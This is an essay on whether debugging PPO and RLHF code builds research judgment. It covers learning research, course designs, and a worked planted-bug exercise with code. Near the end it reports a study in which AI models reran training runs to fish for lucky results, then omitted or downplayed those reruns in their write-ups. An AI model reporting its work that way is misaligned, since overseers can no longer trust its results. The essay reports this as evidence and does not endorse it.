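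The project also changed how Rahtz worked. When a run takes ten hours, trying the first idea that comes to mind can easily use up a week. Rahtz began to spend half an hour or more listing possible causes before each run, and sometimes went several days without starting one. Rahtz also kept a log of the question each run was meant to answer. Before launching a run, Rahtz asked how surprising a failure would be and, if the answer was "not very", imagined that the run had failed and fixed whatever came to mind as the reason. Near the end, Rahtz ran three more copies of a job that had once succeeded, and only one worked.

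These habits match the first three parts of the definition closely. But Rahtz had hoped to become a better researcher, and concluded that the project greatly improved engineering ability but did little for research ability. For Rahtz, the harder part of research is finding ideas that are both interesting and tractable, and debugging gives little practice at that. Some of the engineering improvement Rahtz describes was also specific to reinforcement learning, such as recognizing common mistakes in the field.

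Despite the lesson about following up surprises, Rahtz's account leaves one unexplained. During a final cleanup, Rahtz noticed that the reward predictor was mistakenly applying different dropout to the two clips it was comparing. Correcting this stopped training from working at all, although the predictor was as accurate as before.

The GPT-2 movie-review project from the last section, whose author copied each score to every token, is closer to a classroom exercise. Its author made more than 50 runs and summarized the effects of twelve changes, from the clipping range to the wording of the prompt. Although the reward curve looked good, the author read the samples, saw that the highest-scoring reviews repeated words like "awful" and "terrible", and concluded that the policy was exploiting the classifier.

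Fifty runs gave the author plenty of practice at tuning, but the same write-up shows less sign of practice at ruling out explanations, even where a quick check could have tested them. When whitening the rewards made the value predictions drift upward, the author's explanation was that the rewards had kept their positive mean. The printed whitening function subtracts the mean by default, so this can be right only if the run overrode the default. The author also started dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.8, but the printed change affected only the rollout. If the update pass still used the raw logits, the probability ratios would no longer have started at 1. The author doesn't mention repeating runs with different seeds, so some of the twelve effects may be noise.

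Other accounts are more modest. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* describes much of two years and thousands of runs spent training an agent for a strategy game, partly to learn how to tackle nontrivial machine learning problems. The writer came away with workflows and intuitions, and a sense of having much left to learn. *Pong from pixels without reading Pong from Pixels* offers a small example of knowing when to stop. After training an agent with neural network code written from scratch, a student decided to try a new algorithm instead of rewriting the same program until it was perfect.

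All of these people got something working and then chose to write about it. Someone who gave up after weeks on a bug would probably not have published an essay. The writers also judge their own improvement from memory, and Rahtz suspects that hindsight shaped at least one recommendation, to log as many metrics as possible. The accounts are good evidence that debugging can change how a person works, but they don't show how often it does or whether the same person would have learned as much from another project of the same length.

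### Which lessons outlast PPO

The first argument against the exercise is that much of what it teaches applies only to a particular library or algorithm. For example, one library's `generate` function restores an EOS ID that the user had removed. Other details are specific to PPO. Lambert says PPO doesn't need GAE, but knows of nobody who uses anything else. A student therefore has to learn GAE to use PPO, but won't need it for GRPO.

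The table sorts the pitfalls by whether they also arise in three other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored pairs of chosen and rejected completions. It compares the policy's log-probabilities with the reference model's and needs no reward model or sampling during training.

| Pitfall | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting logits by one token, masking the prompt and padding, keeping EOS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
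| Keeping the reference model fixed, turning dropout off when comparing log-probabilities | No | Yes | Yes |
| Matching log-probabilities to the sampling settings, starting ratios at 1 | No | No | Yes |
| Choosing a KL estimator and where to apply it | No | No | If it has a penalty |
| Reading the reward at the right token, scaling it against β | No | No | With a learned reward |
| Initializing the value head, setting λ, clipping values | No | No | No |
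| Matching OpenAI's 2019 code | No | No | No |

Most of the list also applies to GRPO, which is a reasonable answer to the complaint that courses and laboratories have moved to methods without a value head. Several of the 2025 and 2026 reasoning projects described earlier still trained a value network. Much less of the list applies to DPO, and only the first row applies to supervised fine-tuning.

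In *Q&A 2*, Lambert advises readers who want programming exercises to start with DPO or supervised fine-tuning, because neither needs a reward-model server or a rollout loop. A student who first gets the mask and the token shift right in supervised fine-tuning, where much less can go wrong, can also rule them out when PPO fails later. Rahtz similarly advises people who need a reinforcement learning algorithm as one component of a larger system not to write it themselves, because they will never be sure whether a failure comes from the algorithm or from the rest of the system.

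Debugging PPO also takes time from other work. ARENA's course spends one week on reinforcement learning, so a padding bug that takes a day to fix uses up a fifth of it. The student could have spent that day on an alignment question, such as how far a policy can be optimized against a small reward model before a larger one's scores diverge. Some people in AI safety argue that participants in such courses would gain more from a series of week-long research projects. ARENA's staff agree only for participants who already know the course material, which people tend to struggle to work through alone. As a middle option, Rahtz suggests building both kinds of skill by finding an interesting paper that comes with clean code and extending it.

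The table sorts facts, though, so it can't settle whether debugging PPO builds judgment. A student could forget every row and still have learned to predict a result before launching a run. That habit may or may not carry over to a new program, and psychologists have studied this kind of transfer in other subjects.

### Productive failure

The most encouraging research on learning from difficult exercises is about productive failure, a teaching method that Manu Kapur developed. Students first try to solve a problem that depends on a concept they haven't been taught, and usually fail. A teacher then explains the concept by building on their attempts. The theory is that by trying and failing, students draw on what they already know and see where it falls short, so they learn more from the explanation.

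Sinha and Kapur's 2021 meta-analysis combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies of students who solved problems either before or after instruction. Students who solved problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on conceptual knowledge and the ability to apply it to new problems (95 percent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores are normally distributed, the average problem-first student scored higher than about 64 percent of the instruction-first group. The meta-analysis found no clear difference in procedural knowledge (−0.03, interval −0.20 to 0.15).

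The meta-analysis also gives an estimate of 0.87 after correcting for publication bias, which it treats as the true effect. That figure deserves caution because correcting for unpublished failures would normally make an effect smaller. The method uses only statistically significant results, which tend to come from the studies with the largest effects.

The 0.36 figure could be too high for other reasons too. The search started from papers that cite Kapur's own work. Comparisons that followed the productive-failure design closely showed larger benefits, but most of them came from classroom studies without random assignment, where the groups of students could also have differed in their teachers or materials. Those studies averaged 77 percent on a scale of how closely they followed the design, while the randomized experiments averaged 32 percent. A statistical check found no sign that the effect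 of following the design depended on the type of study, but such a difference would be hard to detect because the two types of study overlapped so little on that scale.

*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a news article from ETH Zurich, describes a university course that offered optional problems before five key lectures each semester. About 60 percent of students attempted them. Around 55 percent of students had historically passed the course, and the success rate among those who did the problems was 20 percent higher. The volunteers may have been the more motivated students, so the result is weak evidence that the problems helped.

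For a PPO exercise, the details of the studies matter more than the average effect. About three quarters of the comparisons involved mathematics or physics, and the lessons lasted hours or days. The concept a student lacks in PPO may be similar to the ones taught in those lessons. Someone who has tried putting $k_1$ in the loss and watched the policy drift is probably well prepared for an explanation of why its gradient averages to zero, but they still need that explanation. Group work and instruction that built on students' own solutions were among the best predictors of a large effect, and a student debugging alone has neither.

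The method also depends on students being able to tell that they have failed, and with silent bugs they can't. In studies of domain-general skills, such as the control-of-variables strategy (changing one thing at a time in an experiment), the effect was small and favored instruction first. Sinha and Kapur suggest that, without explicit feedback, learners may not know which of their actions were failures. Controlling variables is close to what people do when debugging, so this small group of results is more relevant to judgment than the headline figure, and it is some evidence against leaving students to work things out.

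### The case for guidance

Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, make the broader objection that searching for a solution uses up working memory, so a novice can search for a long time and remember very little. Working memory can hold only about four to seven new items, and perhaps two or three if a person has to do something with them. A first PPO bug fits this description well, because the student has to think about token positions, masks, probability ratios and advantages at once, all of them new.

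They also distinguish practicing a discipline from learning it. Researchers debug training runs by drawing on examples they have accumulated over years, and a beginner doesn't acquire those examples just by copying the activity. Their evidence on expertise comes from chess, where experts can reproduce positions from real games after a brief look far better than novices can, but do no better when the pieces are placed randomly. If debugging works the same way, much of what looks like judgment is memory of many past failures, and it will help most with programs similar to those the student has already debugged. The line between judgment and knowing the tricks would then be less sharp than the definition above suggests.

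This view rests on experiments like one described in Communications of the ACM. One group solved eight practice problems, while another only read the solutions, which took a fifth of the time. On new problems, the readers were twice as fast and made fewer errors. Applied to PPO, this would mean showing students several complete debugging sessions before asking them to run one. But debugging a run that fails for no visible reason is very different from solving a short problem with a known method.

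Both sides of the productive failure debate want students to receive a full explanation but disagree about when, so their dispute is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Kirschner and colleagues accept that guidance matters less once learners know enough to guide themselves. Many students who implement PPO haven't reached that point. ARENA's 2026 summer participants, a selective group in which 12 of 26 held or were pursuing doctorates, rated their PyTorch skill at only 4.3 out of 10 when they arrived.

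### Does debugging skill transfer?

Researchers have asked a similar question about programming since schools began teaching LOGO, a language designed for children. Its supporters expected writing and fixing programs to teach general problem solving. Education Week (1983) reported that studies at the Bank Street College of Education found no exceptional problem-solving skill that children could transfer to other settings. Roy Pea, who ran the studies, recommended teaching the principles explicitly. In pilot studies of two other LOGO courses, students didn't learn to debug effectively by discovery, even within LOGO.

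Explicit teaching has produced better results. In the most relevant study, *Improving Debugging Skills in the Classroom* (Michaeli and Romeike, 2019), school students took a debugging test, then one group learned a systematic debugging process while a control group continued with debugging exercises. On a second test, the taught group improved significantly more in both debugging performance and confidence. Because the control group was also debugging, practice alone can't explain the difference, which suggests that practice is less effective without a method.

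It is less clear how long such gains last. *PRIMMDebug* (2025), which presents a debugging aid for secondary schools, finds earlier results generally positive but sees no good evidence that students keep using the process they were taught. *Context-Specific Instruction* (2025), an eight-week study of novice programmers, warns that novelty effects can look like learning in single-session experiments.

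This research supports teaching students a debugging process and then letting them apply it to real bugs, with someone available to discuss what they tried. It offers little evidence that spending weeks alone debugging a broken training loop builds general judgment. The habits Rahtz describes may be an exception, or Rahtz may have been unusually good at turning a frustrating experience into a method. School exercises also differ greatly from reinforcement learning projects, since most of these students were children and none had to wait ten hours for a result.

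### What ARENA's figures measure

Alignment courses could provide more direct evidence. ARENA's report on its eighth program, held in London in May and June 2026, compares surveys taken before the first day and on the last day. The 26 participants rated themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert).

| Skill | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in general | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
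| Core concepts | 4.0 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| Building a PPO agent | 2.9 | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| Implementing RLHF with a ready-made PPO | 4.6 | 8.5 | 3.9 |

These are large gains in confidence, but the report includes no final test of skill and no control group. The RLHF question also assumes that PPO already works, so it doesn't cover much of the debugging discussed here. Participants gained more confidence in building a PPO agent, which they had just practiced, than in reinforcement learning as a whole. This may be because the course's benefits were mostly specific to what they practiced, but people may also rate a broad field more cautiously than a single task.

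ARENA asked participants whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, but a significant minority said they had rated themselves too low, which would exaggerate the gains, and two said they had rated themselves too high. Participants also estimated that they would have needed 3.3 weeks to learn the week's reinforcement learning material alone. That estimate only covers learning speed, but one participant thought the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

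Career outcomes are weak evidence too. Six participants had full-time positions in AI safety lined up, but all had received their offers before the program began. Of six others in hiring processes, two had entered them as a direct result of the program. The program admitted 30 people from 571 applications, so its graduates would probably do well without it. ARENA's staff have looked at applicants near the cutoff and found that attending made a difference, but the comparison is unpublished, and they acknowledge that employers may be responding to ARENA's name on the application. ARENA judged both this program and the previous one, which had 29 participants, by four criteria (recruitment, skills, integration into the community and careers), none of which measures whether a participant can find a bug.

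### An experiment that would test it

No published study seems to test whether debugging PPO improves judgment about other training runs. A useful study would randomly assign students who know PyTorch but not RLHF to three groups, each with 20 hours of work. The first group would write PPO from scratch and debug it. The second would learn a debugging process and apply it to a PPO program with planted bugs, discussing each bug afterward. The third would receive a working program and use it to investigate an alignment question. Either all three groups would have the same coding assistant or none would have one.

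Afterwards, every student would debug three unfamiliar programs. The first would be a GRPO loop, which shares many of PPO's pitfalls. The second would be less closely related, such as an image classifier whose accuracy looks excellent because its test images leaked into its training data. The third would have a disappointing curve but no bug. Students would have a fixed compute budget for their runs and would state a probability for each result before seeing it. Graders who didn't know which group each student was in could then score the forecasts, the compute used before finding each cause, whether the student questioned the classifier's accuracy, and how soon they stopped looking for a bug in the third program. Repeating the test two or three months later would show what students had retained.

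If the first group did better only on the GRPO loop, students would mostly have learned details. Better results on the image classifier too would give real support to the claim about judgment. Comparing the first group with the second would show whether writing everything from scratch adds anything to a taught process, and comparing it with the third would show what students gave up by spending those hours debugging. For that last comparison, the students should also design a small experiment, because a debugging-only test would favor the groups that had practiced debugging.

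The main obstacle is size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of $g$ standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{g^2}$$

students. For an effect of 0.36, as in the productive-failure studies, this is about 120 per group, or 360 in total, which is roughly 14 programs the size of ARENA's. A single cohort of 26, split in half, could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations, three times as large. Several courses would have to share the same tests, or each student would have to debug many short programs so that the scores were less noisy.

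## Designing the exercise when AI can write the code

Instructors can't wait for an experiment of that size, and their students now have coding assistants that will write a PPO loop on request. A working program is therefore much weaker evidence of what a student understands than it was a few years ago.

### How current courses set it

ARENA builds up to RLHF in stages. In version 2.0 of the course, students wrote agents for simple gambling problems, implemented PPO on CartPole and then applied RLHF to transformers like the ones they had built in the previous chapter. The exercises are notebooks with tests, and the solutions are in a separate notebook. For RLHF, students complete the `RLHFTrainer` class, and in their first run they reward the model for producing full stops. Sentiment rewards, LoRA and GRPO come later.

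The self-paced guide arena-in-12-weeks selects from these notebooks. Its eighth week covers PPO and RLHF but stops before the sentiment reward. Students run five PPO probes, tiny tasks of the kind Jones recommends, and train an agent on CartPole. They submit passing tests, evidence from every probe, the CartPole curves and the full-stop run. They can also repeat the full-stop run with and without the KL penalty, keeping the starting checkpoint, prompts, seed, sampling settings, completion length, batch size, number of updates and logging definitions the same. Without the penalty, the policy may collect full stops by writing "U.S." or "Python 2.7.12", so the guide puts the generated text next to the score and the KL divergence. It's a pity this comparison is optional, because no other part of the RLHF assignment requires students to control variables and interpret a difference.

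The guide's version of RLHF also leaves out many of the pitfalls in the earlier sections. It computes the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary and puts it in the loss, so students never choose between $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$. Completions have a fixed length. Each token's advantage is the next value prediction minus the current one, except at the last token, where the score replaces the next prediction. In the guide's example, the predictions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 and the score is 2.0, which gives advantages of 0.3, −0.1 and 1.6. GAE with λ = 0.95 would give 1.65, 1.42 and 1.6, so the second token would be reinforced instead of discouraged. These simplifications are sensible for a first attempt, but a student who passes every test may never have handled an EOS token or placed a score in a padded row.

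Some of the guide's checks are good examples for other courses. One changes the value after a terminal state from 123 to −999 and asserts that the advantages stay the same. Another rescores the sampled tokens and asserts that their probabilities match those used in sampling.

Lambert starts from working code instead. Five chapters of the RLHF Book end with suggested experiments, each with a runnable program, settings to vary and a question to answer. The derivations in the lectures serve as the math problems. The course assumes that students know basic PyTorch but no reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's *Course Prereqs*. Students practice predicting and explaining the effect of a setting, but get less practice finding out why a program fails. Lambert's lecture on implementation does list silent bugs to look for.

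A few courses also give marks for judging evidence. In Stanford's *CS234 A3*, students train a simulated hopping robot from preferences. They also compare their own opinion with five of the dataset's labels and say whether they would trust a reward function learned from such data. The question is good, but five labels is a very small sample. If a student agrees with four of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement rate is roughly 28 to 99 percent, and the best answer would point this out.

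### Three designs

| Design | What the student practices | How the student learns of a mistake | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the loop from an empty file | Choosing what to store, what to test and when to stop | Often doesn't | Every student meets different bugs; an assistant can write all of it |
| Completing a scaffold with tests | Turning a formula into code | A test fails and names the function | The test has already located the bug; an assistant can pass the tests |
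| Diagnosing a loop with planted bugs | Listing causes, choosing tests, predicting results | The teacher knows the answer | Students know to expect a bug; they make few design decisions |

*rlhf gpt2* (2025), the movie-review project discussed earlier, shows the benefit of starting from an empty file. Its author, who credits ARENA as an inspiration, had to make every decision and so ran into problems that no scaffold would have contained. But the author had nobody to point out which explanations in the write-up were untested.

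With a scaffold, each test usually checks one function, but many PPO bugs come from how functions interact. For example, a log-probability function can pass its test and still receive the wrong temperature from the trainer. As a compromise, some university courses start students with an almost empty folder and have them connect their own code to the tests through short adapter functions. Students then make the design decisions themselves but can still see from the tests which part is wrong.

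Planted bugs suit a course meant to teach diagnosis, since every student gets the same problem and the teacher can compare how they solved it. The main weakness is that students know there is a bug to find, and including a program with no bug reduces it. A student who "repairs" the correct program has learned to distrust everything, a habit that also wastes time in research.

### A planted bug worked in full

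The task uses the full-stop reward, so that the correct result is predictable. GPT-2 writes 24 tokens per completion at temperature 1 and earns one point for each full stop. The KL coefficient β is 1, the value function has its own network, and the program takes one optimizer step on each rollout of 256 completions. The teacher moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss:

```python
# Correct program
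rewards = -beta * (old_logp - ref_logp) * mask
rewards[rows, last] += scores
# ... GAE, whitening, policy and value losses ...
loss = masked_mean(policy_loss + c * value_loss, mask)

# Program with the planted bug
rewards = torch.zeros_like(old_logp)
rewards[rows, last] += scores
# ... GAE, whitening, policy and value losses ...
loss = masked_mean(policy_loss + c * value_loss
                   + beta * (logp - ref_logp), mask)
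```

This is a believable mistake because GRPO puts its penalty in the loss, and each line looks reasonable by itself. But the added term is $k_1$, whose gradient averages to zero when it is used in the loss, so the penalty doesn't restrain the policy.

Suppose again that each token of the starting model has an independent 5 percent chance of being a full stop. The curves should then behave as follows:

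| Metric, per completion | Start | Correct program settles near | Planted bug moves toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stops | 1.2 | 3.0 | 24 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 1.0 | 72 |
| Full stops minus β times KL | 1.2 | 2.0 | −48 |
| Clip fraction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Students see the faulty program's code and its curves for full stops, KL divergence and clip fraction from two seeds. The clip fraction is always zero with one step per rollout, so it is a distraction. The clue is in the third row, which students have to calculate themselves. Once completions average more than about five full stops, the objective is lower than before training, even though the score is still climbing. Real GPT-2 text doesn't have a constant 5 percent chance of a full stop, so the teacher should run both programs with a few seeds before setting the task.

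The curves may look this way because the KL coefficient β is too small for this reward, the KL penalty has the wrong sign, or the penalty isn't restraining the policy at all. Before each test, students write down the probability of an event. The teacher specifies the event because students could otherwise choose one that is nearly certain.

**Estimating the correct final score.** The optimal policy reweights the starting model's completions by $e^{r/\beta}$, so students can estimate its average score without any training. If completion $i$ from the starting model contains $c_i$ full stops, the estimate is

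$$\hat{S} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\,e^{c_i/\beta}}{\sum_i e^{c_i/\beta}}$$

With 4,096 completions and the 5 percent assumption, the estimate is about 3.0 with a standard error of 0.3. If β had been too small, the estimate would have been close to the score the run reached, so this result rules out the first explanation.

**Checking one token by hand.** Students run the sign test described earlier with the same made-up log-probabilities. With β at 1, the token's reward should be −1. A reversed sign would give +1, and the faulty program gives 0. Students who then search the code will find the penalty in the loss and may reasonably think it belongs there.

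**Measuring the penalty's gradient.** Students take a checkpoint from early in the run, sample fresh completions and compute the gradient of the penalty term alone, once with 256 completions and once with 1,024. If the penalty restrained the policy, the norm of its average gradient would stay well above zero as the batch grew. If the gradient is only noise, using four times as many completions should halve its norm.

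Students repair the program by moving the penalty back into the reward, and they predict where the score will settle. This is the only test that needs a full run.

One student's forecasts might look like this:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimated final score is below 6 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| The hand-made token has a reward of −1 | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Four times the batch roughly halves the gradient | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
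| The repaired program settles between 2 and 4 | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

The average, $B$, is 0.135. It can be converted to marks with $20(1 - B/0.25)$, which gives zero for always answering 50 percent. This student gets 9 out of 20. Four forecasts are too few to measure anyone's calibration well, so a course should add up the scores from several programs.

| Part of the answer | Marks |
|---|---|
| Forecasts, recorded before each test | 20 |
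| Choice of tests, with full marks for finding the cause before any full run | 25 |
| Cause, including why the penalty's gradient averages zero | 25 |
| Repair, compared with the predicted score | 15 |
| Limits of the evidence, including why the zero clip fraction is harmless | 15 |

The scheme doesn't reward writing code. Several papers describe this bug, so an AI assistant could probably find it by reading the program, and could also draft the explanation. A ten-minute conversation in which the student predicts the effect of a new change would show how much of the explanation they understood.

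### What an assistant does to learning

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether students should use an assistant during such an exercise. Its 52 participants programmed in Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio as fast as possible. A randomly chosen half could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

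In Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills*, the group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the group without it, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance. The quiz tested concepts, code reading and debugging, and the gap was widest on debugging. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare question types, but they plausibly attribute the debugging gap to the group without AI running into more errors and having to fix them.

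The results also varied with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
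| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who handed their debugging to the assistant were the slowest and learned the least. Those who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group that had no assistant, so asking about concepts at best preserved learning. The 86 percent figure is the average of two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may already have been stronger programmers.

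Larger experiments have found similar effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials by Liu et al. with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In a smaller trial by Barcaui, students who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

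For a PPO exercise, this suggests letting students ask an assistant why the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is zero, but not what is wrong with their program. This rule is hard to enforce. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and in another, 25 percent did so despite an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem with screen recordings, which few courses would want. Marking forecasts and conversations is more practical, because students then gain less from breaking the rule.

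The study's findings may not apply well to PPO. Errors in a small Trio program usually show up at once, so people without an assistant could learn from them. PPO bugs can be silent, which is a reason to supply tests or planted bugs whether or not AI is allowed. The study also used a chat assistant running a 2024 model, and Shen and Tamkin expect more harm to learning from agents that need fewer questions from the user.

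### What AI now does in this work

In May 2026, the AI research newsletter Import AI reported that most people its author meets at leading laboratories write code entirely through AI and increasingly use it to write tests and check the code. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, although agents' total effort was still below people's in June.

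AI has also become good at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, including training language models and modeling human preferences. Each model only designed experiments and interpreted their results, while a fixed coding agent ran them with a limit of 40 hours on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with 2.3 times less computing time (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about $280 per attempt compared with $9,100 for a person. The best models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

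Models did worse at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. The problems also came with a fast, reliable score, which research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four problems, the older Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. In another test, they made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Those habits also help in the planted-bug task. Its efficiency rose by 38 percent, but the interval for this estimate also includes no change.

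Inventing a method is harder for the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to devise a new way of training language models. They compared the results with self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention that neither model had been exposed to. After adjusting for slower training, they found that Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement, apparently by adapting existing methods, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

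Both models also reran nearly identical training runs and reported lucky results. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentions them only in passing, and Sol's write-up omits its reruns entirely. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves. The newer Fable 5.1, which had probably seen SDPO in its training data, tried to implement it and stopped after several negative experiments. SDPO does work, so the cause was presumably a bug or a bad setting. A student faces the same problem when a correct formula produces a flat curve.

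### Does debugging by hand still matter?

There is a good case that the exercise matters less now. Few researchers will write a PPO loop by hand again, and an agent can run the ratio test or the one-token check as easily as a person can. If models keep improving at the current rate, they may soon do most of the diagnosis too.

The opposing argument is that someone who accepts an agent's training code has to know what correct code would do. In the planted-bug task, the program runs, the reward rises and the penalty is visibly present. To reject the code, a person has to know that the score should have stopped near 3, or that a term can have the right value and a useless gradient. A second agent can help check the code. Jaffe and Sherburn used one to look for cheating in their experiments, then manually confirmed every case it flagged. But two agents can miss the same error, just as two scoring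 passes agree perfectly when both omit the temperature.

The argument for checking is stronger, but it supports only part of the traditional exercise. A reviewer needs to know what each quantity means, what value it should have at the start and what result the objective implies. Writing every line is one way to learn this, but probably not the fastest. This knowledge isn't enough, because Owen and Bye's models understood that their reruns inflated the results and reported them anyway. A reviewer also has to ask how many runs there were and how much they vary, and students learn to ask this from a PPO exercise only if they have to repeat runs.

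A course with one week for RLHF could have students write the log-probability, KL and advantage functions by hand, since these are short and nearly every check depends on them. An agent could then write the rest of the training loop. Students could spend the time saved on two or three programs with planted bugs and on the matched runs with and without the KL penalty, using several seeds for each. For a final task, they could receive an agent's training code, training curves and a confident write-up, plus enough compute for one full run, and decide whether to accept the result.
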